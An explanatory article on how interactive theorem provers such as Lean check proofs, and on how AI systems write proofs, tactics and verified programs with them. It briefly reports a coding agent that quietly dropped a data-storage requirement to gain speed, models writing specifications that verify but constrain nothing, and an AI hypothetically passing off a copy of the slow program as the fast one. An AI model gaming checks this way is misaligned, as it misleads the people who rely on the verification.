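# AI systems that write proofs, tactics and verified programs in interactive theorem provers

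## How an interactive theorem prover checks a proof

An interactive theorem prover is software that checks a formal proof as a person or an AI system builds it step by step. The best known are Lean, Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Isabelle. Mathematicians use them to check whether a long argument is correct, and engineers use them to prove that programs do what they should. Amazon Web Services uses Lean to verify core components of Cedar, an authorization language behind some of its cloud services, and Google DeepMind used Lean to build its mathematics system AlphaProof, according to staff of both companies on Lean's website. Language models and agents built from them now use these provers to write proofs, commands that produce proofs, and programs with proofs of correctness.

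A language model can write a fluent argument containing a false step that a human referee may need weeks to find. An interactive theorem prover rejects such a step, which makes it attractive for AI. The value of a rejection or a passed check depends on exactly what the prover checks and what it assumes.

### Propositions as types, proofs as terms

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3 has the type `Nat`, the natural numbers, written `3 : Nat`, and a function from natural numbers to natural numbers has the type `Nat → Nat`. A mathematical proposition is also a type, and its elements are its proofs, so `t : p` means that `t` is a proof of `p`. To prove `p`, one constructs an expression (a term) of type `p`. Lean checks the proof by checking that the term has this type, much as compilers check types in ordinary programs.

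Logical connectives correspond to familiar programming constructions. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that takes any proof of p and returns a proof of q. A proof of "p and q" is a pair, formed with `And.intro`. False is a type with no elements, and a proof of "not p" is a function from p to False. A proof of "for every x, P(x)" is a function that takes an x and returns a proof of P(x). The chapter *Propositions and Proofs* in Theorem Proving in Lean 4 gives the example of a function that takes two arguments and returns the first. This is an ordinary program when the arguments are numbers, but when they are proofs of p and of q, the same expression proves that p implies that q implies p. Logicians call this correspondence the Curry–Howard isomorphism, or "propositions as types".

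Lean's kernel, the small part of the prover that checks finished proofs, treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, whereas two programs that return different numbers are not interchangeable. A sprawling machine-written proof is therefore as good as an elegant one for any later work that builds on the theorem.

### One theorem from source text to kernel

The following theorem is a renamed version of an example in the *Tactics* chapter of *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*. The symbol ∧ means "and" and groups to the right, so the conclusion means "a, and also both b and a".

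```lean
theorem sandwich (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : a ∧ b ∧ a := by
  apply And.intro
  exact ha
  apply And.intro
  exact hb
  exact ha
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. Given two arbitrary propositions `a` and `b`, a proof `ha` of `a` and a proof `hb` of `b`, the theorem must produce a proof of `a ∧ b ∧ a`. The word `by` opens a list of tactics. A tactic is a command that runs a program to change the proof state and build part of the proof. The proof state consists of the open goals, each with its available hypotheses. At the start there is one goal. Lean displays the hypotheses `ha : a` and `hb : b` to the left of a turnstile (⊢) and the conclusion to its right.

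`apply And.intro` works backwards. `And.intro` makes a proof of "x and y" from a proof of x and a proof of y. Lean matches "x and y" against the goal, finds that x must be `a` and y must be `b ∧ a`, and replaces the goal with these two smaller ones. `exact ha` then offers `ha` as a complete proof of the goal `a`, and that goal disappears. Behind the scenes each open goal corresponds to a gap in an unfinished proof term, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*. The tactics fill the gaps:

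| Tactic | Goals that remain | Proof term so far |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | `a ∧ b ∧ a` | `?x` |
| `apply And.intro` | `a` and `b ∧ a` | `And.intro ?x ?y` |
| `exact ha` | `b ∧ a` | `And.intro ha ?y` |
| `apply And.intro` | `b` and `a` | `And.intro ha (And.intro ?y ?z)` |
| `exact hb` | `a` | `And.intro ha (And.intro hb ?z)` |
| `exact ha` | none | `And.intro ha (And.intro hb ha)` |

A person sees the goals in an editor window after each line, and an AI system can receive the same information as text. The finished term does not record which tactics produced it. A shorter script, `apply And.intro ha` and then `exact And.intro hb ha`, yields the same term, and an author could also type the term directly, without tactics.

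Between the source text and the kernel stands the elaborator, which turns what a user writes into fully explicit terms. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes the sequence. Lean parses one command at a time into a syntax tree, expands abbreviations (macros), and elaborates the result into its core language; running the tactics is part of elaboration. In the example the elaborator has to supply something no user bothers to write. `And.intro` takes four arguments, because besides the two proofs it needs the two propositions that they prove. The term that reaches the kernel is therefore this one, where `@` signals that nothing is left implicit:

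```lean
fun (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) =>
  @And.intro a (And b a) ha (@And.intro b a hb ha)
```

In real projects the elaborator does far more. For example, it works out which addition a plus sign refers to. It also rewrites recursive functions using a few primitive forms of recursion, which also proves that the functions always terminate.

The kernel now computes the type of the term. The inner `@And.intro b a` requires a proof of `b` and a proof of `a`. `hb` and `ha` have those types, so the inner expression proves `And b a`. The outer one requires proofs of `a` and `And b a` and receives both, so the whole body proves `And a (And b a)`. The kernel compares this with the statement and finds that they agree. Lean then adds `sandwich` to its environment, the table of accepted definitions and theorems, and later proofs may use it. The kernel does not search or fill in missing arguments.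 Lean's official kernel is a C++ program, and other developers have written independent versions in Rust and in Lean.

### Why nobody has to trust a tactic

If a bug in `exact` put `hb` into the gap where `ha` belongs, the kernel would reject the term, because the outer `@And.intro` requires a proof of `a` there and `hb` is a proof of `b`. This is why, according to The Lean Language Reference, the worst outcome of a bug in a tactic is "a confusing error message, rather than an incorrect ..."

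The general principle is called the de Bruijn criterion. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing independent checkers, uses computer scientist Adam Chlipala's definition, under which a prover meets the criterion if it produces proof terms in a small core language, even if it finds them through complicated procedures. Users can then ignore bugs in the search and rely on the small checker at the end. This property is crucial for AI because a language model that guesses the next tactic is another unreliable way to find proof terms, and Lean was designed to handle unreliable search.

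Tactics are programs, so users can write their own. *A Metaprogramming Framework for Formal Verification* (Ebner, Ullrich and colleagues, 2017) describes how an earlier version of Lean let users do this in Lean itself. Its opening example, the tactic `assumption`, takes about ten lines. The tactic reads the current goal, tries to match each hypothesis with it, and either closes the goal with a hypothesis that matches or fails if none matches. Writing code like this, which works on the prover's own expressions and proof states, is called metaprogramming. Decision procedures, algorithms that settle every question of a fixed class such as linear inequalities, can be much larger, but the same rule applies to the terms they produce.

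The rule even covers tactics whose own code breaks the rules of the logic. Aesop, a widely used library that searches for proofs, contains a type definition that Lean's kernel would reject. Its developers marked the definition `unsafe`, which keeps it out of proofs but allows it in the code that searches for them. As *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out, people can still export and verify the proofs Aesop finds without verifying Aesop itself.

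All this protects the proof, and only the proof. The trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for a checked result to mean what it says, still contains several other things:

- Lean's logic has to be consistent, and the kernel has to implement it correctly. A soundness bug would let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, which is one reason for the independent checkers.
- The elaborator has to translate the statement and its definitions as the reader understands them. As a participant in a discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* observed, it is irrelevant how the proof comes out of elaboration, but the theorem statement has to come out right.
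- The finished proof has to pass through the kernel at all. Metaprograms have wide access to Lean's internals, and a hostile one can try to insert a theorem unchecked or change the notation in which the statement appears.
- Anyone who runs a verified program also relies on the compiler, because the kernel checks the program's definition and never sees the machine code.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends a stricter procedure that rechecks them outside the environment in which they were built.

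### Axioms and "sorry"

An axiom is a constant that someone declares to have a certain type without giving a term of that type. If the type is a proposition, Lean then treats the proposition as proved. A user can declare an axiom of type `False` and derive `1 = 0` from it in one line, and the kernel will accept the proof. Lean cannot check that a new axiom is consistent with the rest, but it does track which axioms each proof depends on.

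Three axioms are standard in Lean, and Lean's *Axioms* describes them as known to be consistent:

- `propext`, propositional extensionality, has the type `(a ↔ b) → a = b`. Two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound` concerns quotients, types in which related elements become one. It yields an equality between the images of `x` and `y` whenever the chosen relation holds between them. Lean's mathematical library uses quotients to define a multiset as a list whose order does not matter, as the mathlib Community described in *The Lean Mathematical Library* (2020).
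- `Classical.choice` has the type `Nonempty α → α`. Given only a proof that a type has some element, it produces one. It implies the usual axiom of choice, and Lean's proof of the law of excluded middle ("p or not p") rests on it.

Most working mathematicians accept all of this without question, so a theorem that depends only on these three counts as fully proved.

In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. An author can write it wherever Lean expects a proof, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. This is useful for planning, because an author can state ten lemmas, put `sorry` under each, check that the main theorem follows from them, and fill the gaps later. The placeholder invokes an axiom, `sorryAx`, which can stand for an element of any type. It can therefore prove any statement, so a finished proof must not contain it.

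Lean's editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if the proof uses a lemma whose own proof ends in `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals such gaps by listing every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. For `sandwich`, the list is empty. If the list for another theorem contains `sorryAx`, part of the argument is missing. An unfamiliar name means that somebody added an assumption. A name containing `_native` means that compiled code did a calculation and the kernel accepted the result without checking it, so trusting the theorem also requires trusting the compiler.

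### Specifications

To prove a program correct one needs a statement of what "correct" means. A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do, and a verified program is a program with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. Sorting is the classic example. For a function `f` from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, one line is enough:

```lean
∀ xs : List Nat, Ordered (f xs) ∧ Permutation (f xs) xs
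```

A sorting function is correct if, for every list, its output is in ascending order and contains the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the Rocq textbook Software Foundations, uses essentially this definition. It tests its sorting function on the opening digits of pi, which checks only one list, and also proves by induction that the function is correct for all lists. The proof shows that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves it ordered, and that inserting neither loses nor duplicates anything. Since the function sorts by repeated insertion, its output meets both conditions.

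It is tempting to write only `Ordered (f xs)`, since order is what people have in mind when they think of sorting. But a function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets that requirement, because an empty list has no two elements out of order. Teaching material from the University of Washington, *Another classic mis-specification*, has a version for arrays: a loop that overwrites the array with the numbers 1 to n leaves it perfectly ordered and destroys the data. A prover would certify either program without complaint. The permutation clause alone is too weak as well, since a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. (The Lean course text *Specifications in Practice* gives the empty list as its example here too, which is a slip: the empty list is not a permutation of a list with elements in it. People who teach specifications get them wrong in prose, where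 no kernel is checking.)

Even the full line sets no limit on running time, and if records with equal keys should stay in their original order, it needs a further clause. The wording also affects how hard the proof is. "Each element is at most its right-hand neighbor" and "for any two positions i < j, the element at i is at most the element at j" describe the same lists, but Software Foundations rates the key lemma three stars for difficulty with the first definition and five with the second.

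### Interactive provers and solver-based verifiers

Much verified software is written with a different family of tools, which includes Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications, and Verus, which does a similar job for Rust. The programmer annotates each function with what it requires and ensures, and each loop with an invariant, a condition that holds on every pass. From the code and annotations, the tool computes proof obligations, logical formulas that together imply that the code meets its specification. It sends them to an automatic solver, usually Z3, which is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver and handles logic combined with theories of numbers, arrays and the like. The solver searches for a counterexample, and if it reports that none can exist, the programmer doesn't have to write a proof.

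The invariants can still take thought. Filliâtre's *Insertion sort (arrays)* verifies insertion sort in Why3, another tool of this family, with the two halves of the sorting specification as two `ensures` lines. While the inner loop shifts elements to make room, the array holds one value twice and is missing another, so it is not a permutation of the input. The invariant must therefore state that the array would be a permutation if the program put the missing value back. When the solver fails to prove an obligation, there is ordinarily no proof state to work on, so the programmer adds a hint, such as an intermediate assertion, and tries again. The trusted base is also larger than a kernel, since it normally includes the obligation generator and the solver. AI systems write for both families, and *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) sets them tasks in Dafny,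 Verus and Lean.

Leonardo de Moura, a principal author of the SMT solver Z3, launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. The Lean Language Reference's *Introduction* describes Lean's aim as combining the trust that comes with a small kernel and the convenience of SMT solvers. Lean's tactic `grind` uses solver techniques. For instance, one call proves that no integers x and y satisfy both 27 ≤ 11x + 13y ≤ 45 and −10 ≤ 7x − 9y ≤ 4. Unlike Dafny's solver, `grind` has to produce a term that the kernel accepts, and if it fails, the user can continue by hand from the open goal.

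Rocq is the prover most closely related to Lean. Both build on the calculus of inductive constructions, a type theory in which propositions are types. Rocq's *Proof mode* describes a workflow similar to Lean's, in which a theorem command opens a proof, tactics transform the goals, and `Qed` closes the proof. Like Lean and unlike Dafny, Rocq has a kernel that rechecks the finished term. Rocq users have traditionally written tactics in separate languages such as Ltac, and they import classical principles like excluded middle when they want them.

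Isabelle provides the same kind of assurance by making theorems values of a protected data type that only the kernel's few inference rules can create. Any tactic that produces a theorem must therefore have gone through the kernel. Its main logic, higher-order logic, does not treat proofs as terms, and by default Isabelle stores no proof object to recheck. Isabelle also makes heavy use of automatic solvers. Its tool Sledgehammer sends a goal to several solvers at once and uses their results as clues when looking for a proof that Isabelle's kernel will accept, whereas Dafny would accept a solver's result. Isabelle's tactics are written in Standard ML, a different language from the one used to state theorems.

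## The case for one language for programs and proofs

Proving a program correct usually takes two languages. Logicians call the language under study, such as C, the object language. The metalanguage is the language in which people state and prove facts about it. Fedorin (2026) explains in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that the two tend to differ because C is poorly suited to mathematics and a language built for rigor becomes quite specialized.

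De Moura argues that AI should instead write programs, specifications, proofs and tactics in a single language. He has in mind Lean, which he designed, and he made the case most fully in two essays of February 2026. He is also chief architect of the nonprofit that develops Lean. According to Lorica's *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), he is a vice president at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which uses Lean. Asked about Lean's competitors in The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean*, he called himself "completely biased". His case combines five claims, some much stronger than others.

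### One definition to run and to prove

De Moura argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a verification platform needs code and proofs in one system, "with no translation gap". A function written in Lean is a program that Lean can compile and run. It is also a mathematical definition that theorems can refer to by name. When the program is in another language, a person, a tool or an AI has to write a model of it in the prover's language, and the theorem is about the model. If the model differs from the program, the proof can be valid while the program is wrong.

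The tool *Formal* shows how wide this gap can be. An agent reads a function in a language such as Python and writes a Lean model of it, and the tool compares the two on inputs listed beside the model. In one example, the function `wrap` brings an index into range. The theorem about the model covers all integers, but the comparison with the Python file covers only five pairs of numbers. An agent can easily get this model wrong for negative sizes by copying the `%` operator across, since `7 % -3` is −2 in Python and 1 in Lean. The example lists that pair, but nothing forces an agent to include it.

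*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a larger case, in which Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the company's software kit for building agents, mostly in Lean. This produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. The bugs were real, and Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result, but they add that such a run does not yet establish whether the code is correct, because a checked proof applies only to its own model and specification. A program written in Lean from the start needs no separate model.

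### Goals instead of a verdict

De Moura's second claim is that Lean gives a model more feedback than Z3 does. He told The Peterman Post that Z3 in effect has only one proof step, "solve". A failure alone does not show whether the program is wrong, the invariant is too weak or the solver ran out of time. In Lean, a model can read the remaining goals and hypotheses after each tactic, find the step that went wrong and keep the steps that worked.

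He also considers solver proofs fragile. A colleague at Amazon uses the term "proof instability" for this problem, in which merely swapping the two halves of "A and B" can make a working proof fail. A pipeline that depends on such proofs may break whenever somebody updates the solver.

De Moura knows Z3's weaknesses well because he built its heuristics, but he draws the contrast with Lean too sharply. Solver-based verifiers usually report which condition failed, and intermediate assertions can narrow down the fault. When the program is wrong, a solver can sometimes supply a concrete input that breaks it, which is more useful than a stuck goal. Lean code is not stable either, since new versions of Lean often break libraries. Lean's advantage is that broken proofs are easier to repair. If a call to `grind` stops working, an agent can replace it with smaller steps and see which one fails.

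### A shared library and home-made tactics

Proofs about programs soon require general mathematical facts. Verifying a cryptographic routine, for instance, requires number theory. Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, contains more than 200,000 theorems, and a program written in Lean uses the same numbers and lists as those theorems, so a lemma applies without conversion. But proofs about programs also require facts about machine integers, memory and concurrency, which have always been outside Mathlib's scope. CSLib, a newer project with backers at Stanford, Amazon and Google DeepMind, is intended to be the equivalent library for computer science.

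De Moura argues that the AI field has already chosen Lean, writing that every major AI system with a medal-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad used it. The Olympiad claim is wrong, because in 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level with proofs in ordinary prose. A month after making this claim, in *Lean*, a talk at the University of Minnesota, de Moura (2026) limited it to systems that wrote formal proofs. Even the limited claim is evidence about competition mathematics, where Mathlib matters most, and only indirectly about software.

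The fourth claim is about tactics. In *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, de Moura compares each tactic to a move in a game. With only basic moves, routine reasoning takes hundreds of steps, and a language model wastes effort on them much as it would on long arithmetic. A stronger tactic shortens the search and the finished proof, and short proofs make better training data. Because Lean's tactics are Lean programs, an AI that keeps repeating the same steps can write a tactic for them in the same file and call it a few lines later. When de Moura asks an AI to isolate a fault in Lean, it writes small metaprograms to test its guesses.

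Outsiders have extended Lean without consulting its developers beforehand. The mathematician Patrick Massot built a teaching version in which proofs read like textbook English or French, and Ilya Sergey's group at the National University of Singapore built Veil, a language for verifying distributed protocols. De Moura offers these examples but no measurements, and they don't show that having a single language makes the difference for AI. Isabelle users have long written powerful tactics in Standard ML, and a model fluent in both languages may lose little by switching.

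### A slow program as the specification

The fifth claim is the most original for everyday programming. Specifications are hard to write, but programmers often know a simple, inefficient way to compute what they want. A person can write that slow program as the specification, and an AI can then write a fast one and prove that the two always give the same result.

Adding up a list is a small example. In Lean, `x :: xs` is a list with first element `x` and remainder `xs`.

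```lean
def slowSum : List Nat → Nat
  | []      => 0
  | x :: xs => x + slowSum xs

def sumFrom (acc : Nat) : List Nat → Nat
  | []      => acc
  | x :: xs => sumFrom (x + acc) xs

def fastSum (xs : List Nat) : Nat := sumFrom 0 xs
```

`slowSum` closely follows the definition of a sum. For the list 3, 5, 2 it computes 3 + (5 + (2 + 0)). Every pending addition stays on the stack until the function reaches the end of the list, so a long list can exhaust the stack. `fastSum` keeps a running total, called an accumulator, which goes from 0 to 3, 8 and 10. It does nothing after each recursive call, so the compiler can turn it into a loop.

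The claim to prove is `fastSum xs = slowSum xs` for every list `xs`. The natural method is induction: prove it for the empty list, then assume it for a list `ys` and prove it for `y :: ys`. Both functions return 0 for the empty list. In the second case, after unfolding the definitions, the assumption and the goal are:

```
assumption:  sumFrom 0 ys = slowSum ys
goal:        sumFrom (y + 0) ys = y + slowSum ys
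```

The assumption covers only an accumulator of 0, but after one step the accumulator is `y`. The proof is stuck. The way out is to prove something more general, namely that `sumFrom` adds the sum of the list to *whatever* total it starts from:

```lean
theorem sumFrom_eq (xs : List Nat) :
    ∀ n, sumFrom n xs = n + slowSum xs := by
  induction xs with
  | nil => intro n; rfl
  | cons y ys ih =>
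    intro n
    simp only [sumFrom, slowSum]
    rw [ih]
    omega

theorem fastSum_correct (xs : List Nat) :
    fastSum xs = slowSum xs := by
  simp [fastSum, sumFrom_eq]
```

The assumption, `ih`, now holds for every `n`. After `simp only`, the goal is `sumFrom (y + n) ys = n + (y + slowSum ys)`. Using `ih` with `y + n` as the starting total turns the left side into `y + n + slowSum ys`, and `omega`, a decision procedure for linear arithmetic, proves the two sides equal. The final theorem is the case `n = 0`.

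Lean's textbook *Functional Programming in Lean* works through this example with different names, including a failed attempt, and then shortens the proof with `grind`. The technique is much older than Lean. Course notes written at Northeastern University in 2009 prove the same generalized lemma by hand for functions in Lisp notation. The example also supports de Moura's point about feedback, because a reader can see from the stuck goal that the accumulator needs generalizing.

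In his Minnesota talk, de Moura used a three-line function that applies an operation to every element of a tree. He asked an AI for a tail-recursive version, one that can run as a loop, and a proof that it computes the same result. The AI wrote 70 lines of code and proof without supervision. The fast, tail-recursive version keeps its unfinished work on an explicit stack, which serves as the accumulator, and the key lemmas describe what the function returns for any stack. The method also works on existing C code. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Aristotle, an agent from the company Harmonic, fixed bugs in a library for big-number arithmetic and proved a faster version equivalent to the original.

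A reference program has an advantage over a list of properties because it fixes the output for every input, so a sorting function that always returns the empty list cannot pass. Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues (2026), in *PDD Kit*, warn that a model left to write its own specification tends to choose statements that verify but rule out almost nothing, which they call "vibe verification". Proving the model's code equivalent to a program that a person wrote avoids this.

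A reference program sometimes specifies too much. A better compressor should be free to produce different, shorter output than a naive one, so the right specification is that decompression recovers the original data. An agent proved this property after converting the compression library zlib to Lean. A function from inputs to outputs also leaves out much of what people want from software. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store the data. A reference program that kept its records in memory would not have ruled that out.

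### Below the source code

`fastSum_correct` is a theorem about two mathematical functions, and Lean's logic doesn't model stack use or running time. An AI asked for a fast sum could return a copy of `slowSum` under a new name, and the theorem would still hold. `fastSum` is preferable only because of how the compiler treats it. According to Lean's textbook, the compiler eliminates only direct tail calls, in which a function calls itself.

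Lean's compiler produces C code, which an ordinary C compiler turns into machine code, as the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* describes. The runtime and the most basic operations are written in C and C++, according to an older talk from Lean's developers. So "no translation gap" is accurate for the source text, but that text must still be translated to run on a machine.

Another objection is speed. De Moura says that Lean's performance is comparable to that of Haskell and OCaml, two older functional languages, and that work continues on code that has to run faster. He writes that the real comparison is between verified and unverified code, not between Lean and C. But that leaves out verified Rust, since a program checked with Verus compiles and runs like any other Rust program.

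### Verifying code in other languages

Most of the software that the world depends on is written in C, C++, Rust and similar languages, and it will not move to Lean soon. De Moura's plan allows for this by first using Lean to verify existing code, then rebuilding the software stack in Lean. The first phase still needs the translation that a single language was meant to avoid. For example, the team verifying Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt works from the Rust code as its engineers wrote it. At a meetup in Paris in April, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented a similar project that targets the protocol and Rust implementation of the messaging service Signal.

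There are several ways to connect a proof to a running program, and each leaves something different to trust besides the kernel and the specification:

| Route | Subject of the theorem | What else has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Write the program in Lean and compile it | Lean source | Lean's compiler and runtime, the C compiler |
| Write it in a prover and extract it to another language | The prover's definition | The extraction tool, the other language's compiler and runtime |
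| Translate existing code into prover functions | The translated functions | The translator, the original compiler |
| Define the programming language inside the prover | The program, as a piece of data | The definition of the language, the original compiler |
| Prove facts about the machine code | The instructions | The model of the processor |

Rocq traditionally uses extraction, which translates a verified function into OCaml or Haskell and drops the proofs. In principle this is very close to what Lean does when it generates C. Lean's advantage is mostly practical, since its users can write, run and debug a program without leaving the prover. Some researchers have also verified the translation. CakeML, for example, has a compiler with a proof that the machine code behaves as the source requires.

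De Moura told The Peterman Post about two techniques for translation in the other direction. A shallow embedding turns each function of the original program into a function in the prover. The tool Aeneas does this for Rust, and the SymCrypt team uses it. Proofs then look much like proofs about native Lean programs. A deep embedding, which people use for C, defines in the prover what every construct of the language means and represents a program as a data structure to reason about. This can capture details such as pointers and memory layout, but the proofs are longer. Both techniques use one translator or one language definition for every program, and many people can test it, so it is a much better foundation than a new model that an agent writes for each file.

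Proofs about machine code remove the need to trust the compiler. They are laborious because the source's names, types and loops are gone, and every recompilation can change the instructions. But AI agents have begun to write them.

### Staying with Rust

Models have to write less of the proof in solver-based languages, and they solved a larger share of the tasks in Dafny than in Lean in the 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues.

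Lavaee and colleagues at GitHub Next and Microsoft Research have built a prototype on this principle. An agent asks the developers what the software should do, and two reviewers must approve the recorded answers. Whatever can be formalized becomes `requires` and `ensures` clauses in ordinary Rust, and Verus checks the agent's code against them. Tests cover the rest, such as user interfaces and external cryptography libraries. The team has not published measurements, but a company can adopt the design without changing its programming language, an advantage that Lean can't easily match.

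Hansen (2026) argues in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language* that even if Lean scaled perfectly and AI could write every proof, it would not matter unless working engineers adopted Lean for the applications they build. Those engineers would also have to understand specifications well enough to know that the AI is proving the right things. Hansen's own design, Magmide, would begin with a type system inspired by Rust and conditions that a solver checks, and add Lean later for harder proofs. On adoption, De Moura argues that programmers' dislike of functional languages matters less once AI writes most of the code. He agrees that engineers must understand specifications, and insists in his essays that people must be able to read the formal statements.

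Learning to write proved programs takes effort. In *Tic-tac-toe meets Lean 4*, Ochagavia needed 20 hours and 1,000 lines to write a proved version of tic-tac-toe. AI can do most of that work, but a person who has never done any of it will find it harder to judge a theorem.

Some engineers doubt that they need a single language. *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software* (Brooker, 2026) describes a Rust library for distributed locks, which keep two computers from doing the same job at once. Brooker, who like de Moura works at AWS, combined several correctness techniques, beginning with an interface that is hard to misuse. The work took about three hours of Brooker's time and a day of an AI agent's. Brooker has not read any of the implementation but expects it to have fewer bugs than anything else from a 30-year career. The code is new, so this is only a forecast, but Brooker has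 long experience building cloud databases.

### A web application in Lean

In October 2026 a developer tested how far Lean has come as a general programming language by using it to build RealWorld, a blogging site that programmers build in many languages to compare the languages. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) reports that the Lean version passed both official test suites, one for the programming interface and one that clicks through the website in a browser.

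The Lean version uses an HTTP server that Lean's standard library gained in April, a Postgres database and Lean functions that generate its pages. Its backend has 1,033 lines, compared with 1,267 in TypeScript, 1,371 in Go and 2,396 in C#. So the language is no obstacle to writing ordinary software. A much larger example is AWS's compiler for AI chips, which has half a million lines of Lean. De Moura told The Peterman Post that the compiler's team uses Lean mainly as a programming language, with some proofs as a bonus.

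Leangineering describes the site as "somewhat" ready for real users. The server handles only a few thousand requests per second per process, mostly because of a bug that Lean's developers have fixed, though the fix is not yet released. A new version of Lean comes out every month. One person, Paul Butcher, wrote ten of the eleven libraries, and most are a few months old. Claude Code wrote nearly all of the application, and AI wrote most of the libraries in much the same way.

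Lean checks the types and theorems no matter who wrote them, which is the strongest part of de Moura's case. But theorems cover only a few parts of the application. The rest is only as reliable as its tests, and password hashing and database access go through C libraries that Lean cannot check. Several safeguards that apply throughout the application, such as typed web addresses and database queries that keep user input separate from commands, are also available in languages without a prover.

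In *A complete production webapp in Lean*, Butcher lists theorems about his own application, a to-do list with sign-in and an AI assistant. They state that the generated HTML is always well formed, that stored chat messages come back unchanged, and that an agent without permission to write reaches no tool that changes anything. The permission theorem covers every request an agent could make, whereas a test suite could only sample them. Butcher also reports that coding agents produce better results in Lean, in less time and with far fewer rounds of debugging. This is one developer's experience with libraries he wrote himself, and he gives no figures for the same application in another language.

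## Experiments on models that write proofs

In a typical experiment, a model receives a formal theorem with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should be, and has to supply the proof. Because the researchers fix the statement and the prover checks the proof, they can compare two designs on the same problems without a human judge. Most of the problems come from competitions. miniF2F has 244 problems at the level of school contests and olympiads, and PutnamBench takes its problems from the Putnam, a very hard contest for undergraduates.

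Researchers have used four main methods: searching for a proof one tactic at a time, writing whole proofs and repairing them from error messages, training a model with the prover's verdict as the reward, and giving a general coding agent access to the prover. The strongest systems combine several of these.

### One tactic at a time

In the oldest method, a model suggests the next step and a search program decides which suggestions to follow. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) traces this method to OpenAI's GPT-f, which worked in the Metamath prover. HyperTree Proof Search then borrowed ideas from game-playing programs, and LeanDojo gave researchers a standard way to extract training data from Mathlib. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, together with a geometry system, reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

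The search builds a tree whose nodes are proof states and whose branches are tactics. At each step the program picks an open node, samples several tactics from the model and runs them. *BFS-Prover* (2025) describes three possible outcomes for each tactic: a new proof state, which joins the queue; a complete proof, which ends the search; or an error, which closes the branch.

Best-first search always expands the open node with the highest score. The simplest score, which *LeanProgress* (2025) uses as its baseline, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tactics along the path:

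```
score = log p(tactic 1) + log p(tactic 2) + ... + log p(tactic L)
```

This ranks paths in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose the model gives tactic A a probability of 0.5 and tactic B a probability of 0.3. The search expands A first. If A's best continuation has a probability of only 0.1, that path's product is 0.05, which is below B's 0.3, so the search expands B next and finds a continuation with probability 0.4.

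| Path | Step 1 | Score | Step 2 | Score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.1 | −3.00 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.4 | −2.12 | 0.12 |

Path B now leads, although A's first step looked better.

The rule is biased against long proofs because every additional step lowers the score. A path of ten steps, each with probability 0.8, scores −2.23, which is below path B even though the model gave every step a high probability. *BFS-Prover* therefore divides the sum by L^α, where L is the number of steps and α is a tunable parameter. With α = 1, the long path scores −0.22 and path B scores −1.06. *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) uses an equivalent score, the geometric mean of the probabilities.

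These probabilities measure how likely the model is to write a tactic, and a likely tactic can still lead to a dead end. *LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving Hinges on Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports that another score of this kind made almost no difference, and concludes that the standard one has serious shortcomings. Other systems add a separate estimate of progress. *LeanProgress* trains a model to predict how many steps remain and gives this prediction a weight of 20%. *HunyuanProver* (2024) also tries Monte Carlo tree search, which combines a critic's score for each node with a bonus for nodes that the search has rarely visited. *IneqAgent* (2026), a system for inequalities, uses whole lemmas as branches. It rates an unfinished proof by averaging a score based on Lean's output and a score from a language model, and a proof counts as finished only when Lean accepts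 it.

Tree search also needs a fast prover. Shen and Shi (2026), in *Keep the Proof State Live*, timed a setup that restarts Lean for every branch. Loading Mathlib took about 60 seconds, and rechecking the proof up to the open goal took an estimated 18 to 735 seconds more, while the tactic itself usually ran in under half a second. They modified Lean's server so that all branches share the loaded library and copy only the few kilobytes that describe the open goals. This made the search 14 times faster on average over 45 prepared proofs. The baseline is slow, since some existing tools already keep Mathlib loaded between attempts.

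### Whole proofs and repair

A model can also write the entire proof at once, so that Lean checks it once instead of after every tactic. The simplest version samples many proofs and keeps any that Lean accepts. Researchers report the result as pass@k, the share of theorems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Ten independent attempts raise a 10% chance of proving a theorem to about 65%, but they raise a one-in-a-million chance only to about one in 100,000.

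Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, found that hard theorems are mostly of the second kind. They tested four general models from Anthropic and Google on 100 PutnamBench problems, and each model solved only around 5% with 20 independent attempts.

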